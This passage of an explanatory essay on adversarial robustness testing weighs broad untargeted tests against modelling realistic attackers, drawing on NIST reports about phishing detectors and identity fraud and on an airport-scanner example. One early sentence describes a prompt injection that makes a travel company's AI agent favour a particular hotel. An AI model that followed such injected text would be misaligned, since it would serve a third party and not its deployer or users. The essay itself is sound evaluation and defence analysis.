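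Zhang and Evans describe the costs as potential harm to whoever deploys the model, while the later paper treats a cost of zero as a sign that attackers have no significant incentive to cause the error. But an error that doesn't harm the deployer can still benefit an attacker or hurt someone else. A travel company may lose nothing when an injection makes its agent favour one of five equally good hotels, yet that hotel has a strong incentive to cause the error. A wrongly flagged passenger may miss a flight while the airport loses nothing. If the matrix contains only the deployer's losses, training will not protect against such errors.

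### Broad tests or realistic attackers

Testers may not be able to foresee who will attack, though everything so far assumes they can. This is the best reason to test the broad untargeted goal. Someone who tests an antivirus program only for missed malware would overlook attacks like the one that got Microsoft's program to quarantine printer code. Attackers with very different aims can use the same sound to mute a speech recogniser. A defence that rules out every wrong label protects against all these aims, including those nobody has thought of.

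Broad tests can also find errors that happen without an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but someone searching for failures might find it quickly. When testing for such errors, it doesn't matter who would gain from them.

Critics reply that such tests often describe attackers who don't exist. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer and colleagues, used the bag over the stop sign as one objection to the usual limits on small changes. Evidence about real attackers supports the objection. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate the websites of banks and other companies to steal passwords. Among 4,600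 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and there was no sign of the mathematical searches common in the research literature.

Those 100 pages may not be typical of all attacks, however, because they came from a set that the detector classified with low confidence and passed on to human analysts. A more sophisticated attack that made the detector accept a phishing page with high confidence would not have been in that set. The study shows that real attackers use simple methods, but it can't show how many use more sophisticated ones.

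NIST's figures for face recognition also suggest that attackers use simple methods and have a narrow goal. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for American state agencies. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits, so they needed the service to accept a false identity. A mistaken rejection would not have helped them. The figure includes only the attempts ID.me noticed, and the ones it missed would be more informative.

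*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts that restricting attackers to tiny changes is unrealistic, but defends tests that do so because a model that fails them will almost certainly fail against an attacker who can do more. This is a good argument about capabilities, but it doesn't carry over to goals. A realistic attacker can usually change more than the standard test allows, yet can use fewer of the resulting errors. Model A failed on 63.5 per cent of all bags in the untargeted test but let only 5 per cent of the weapons through. Failing a broad test is therefore weak evidence that a particular attacker would succeed, though passing one is good evidence that a model also resists narrower goals, as long as the attacker's capabilities are the same.

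That matters because current models rarely pass, as the robust accuracy figures for ImageNet showed. NIST also describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Someone who insists on protection against every wrong label may have to reject every available model, or accept one that resists attacks nobody would want to carry out but makes more errors on ordinary inputs.

Testers can run the experiment before settling on one goal. If the airport attacks both weapons and harmless bags, aims at each wrong action and keeps the result for every bag, it can calculate the smuggler's success rate and the untargeted rate from the same data. If someone later starts using harmless luggage to close lanes, the airport can give that error more weight and compare the models again without running new attacks. It would need new attacks if this attacker could do something the smuggler couldn't, such as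 edit the scanner's images.
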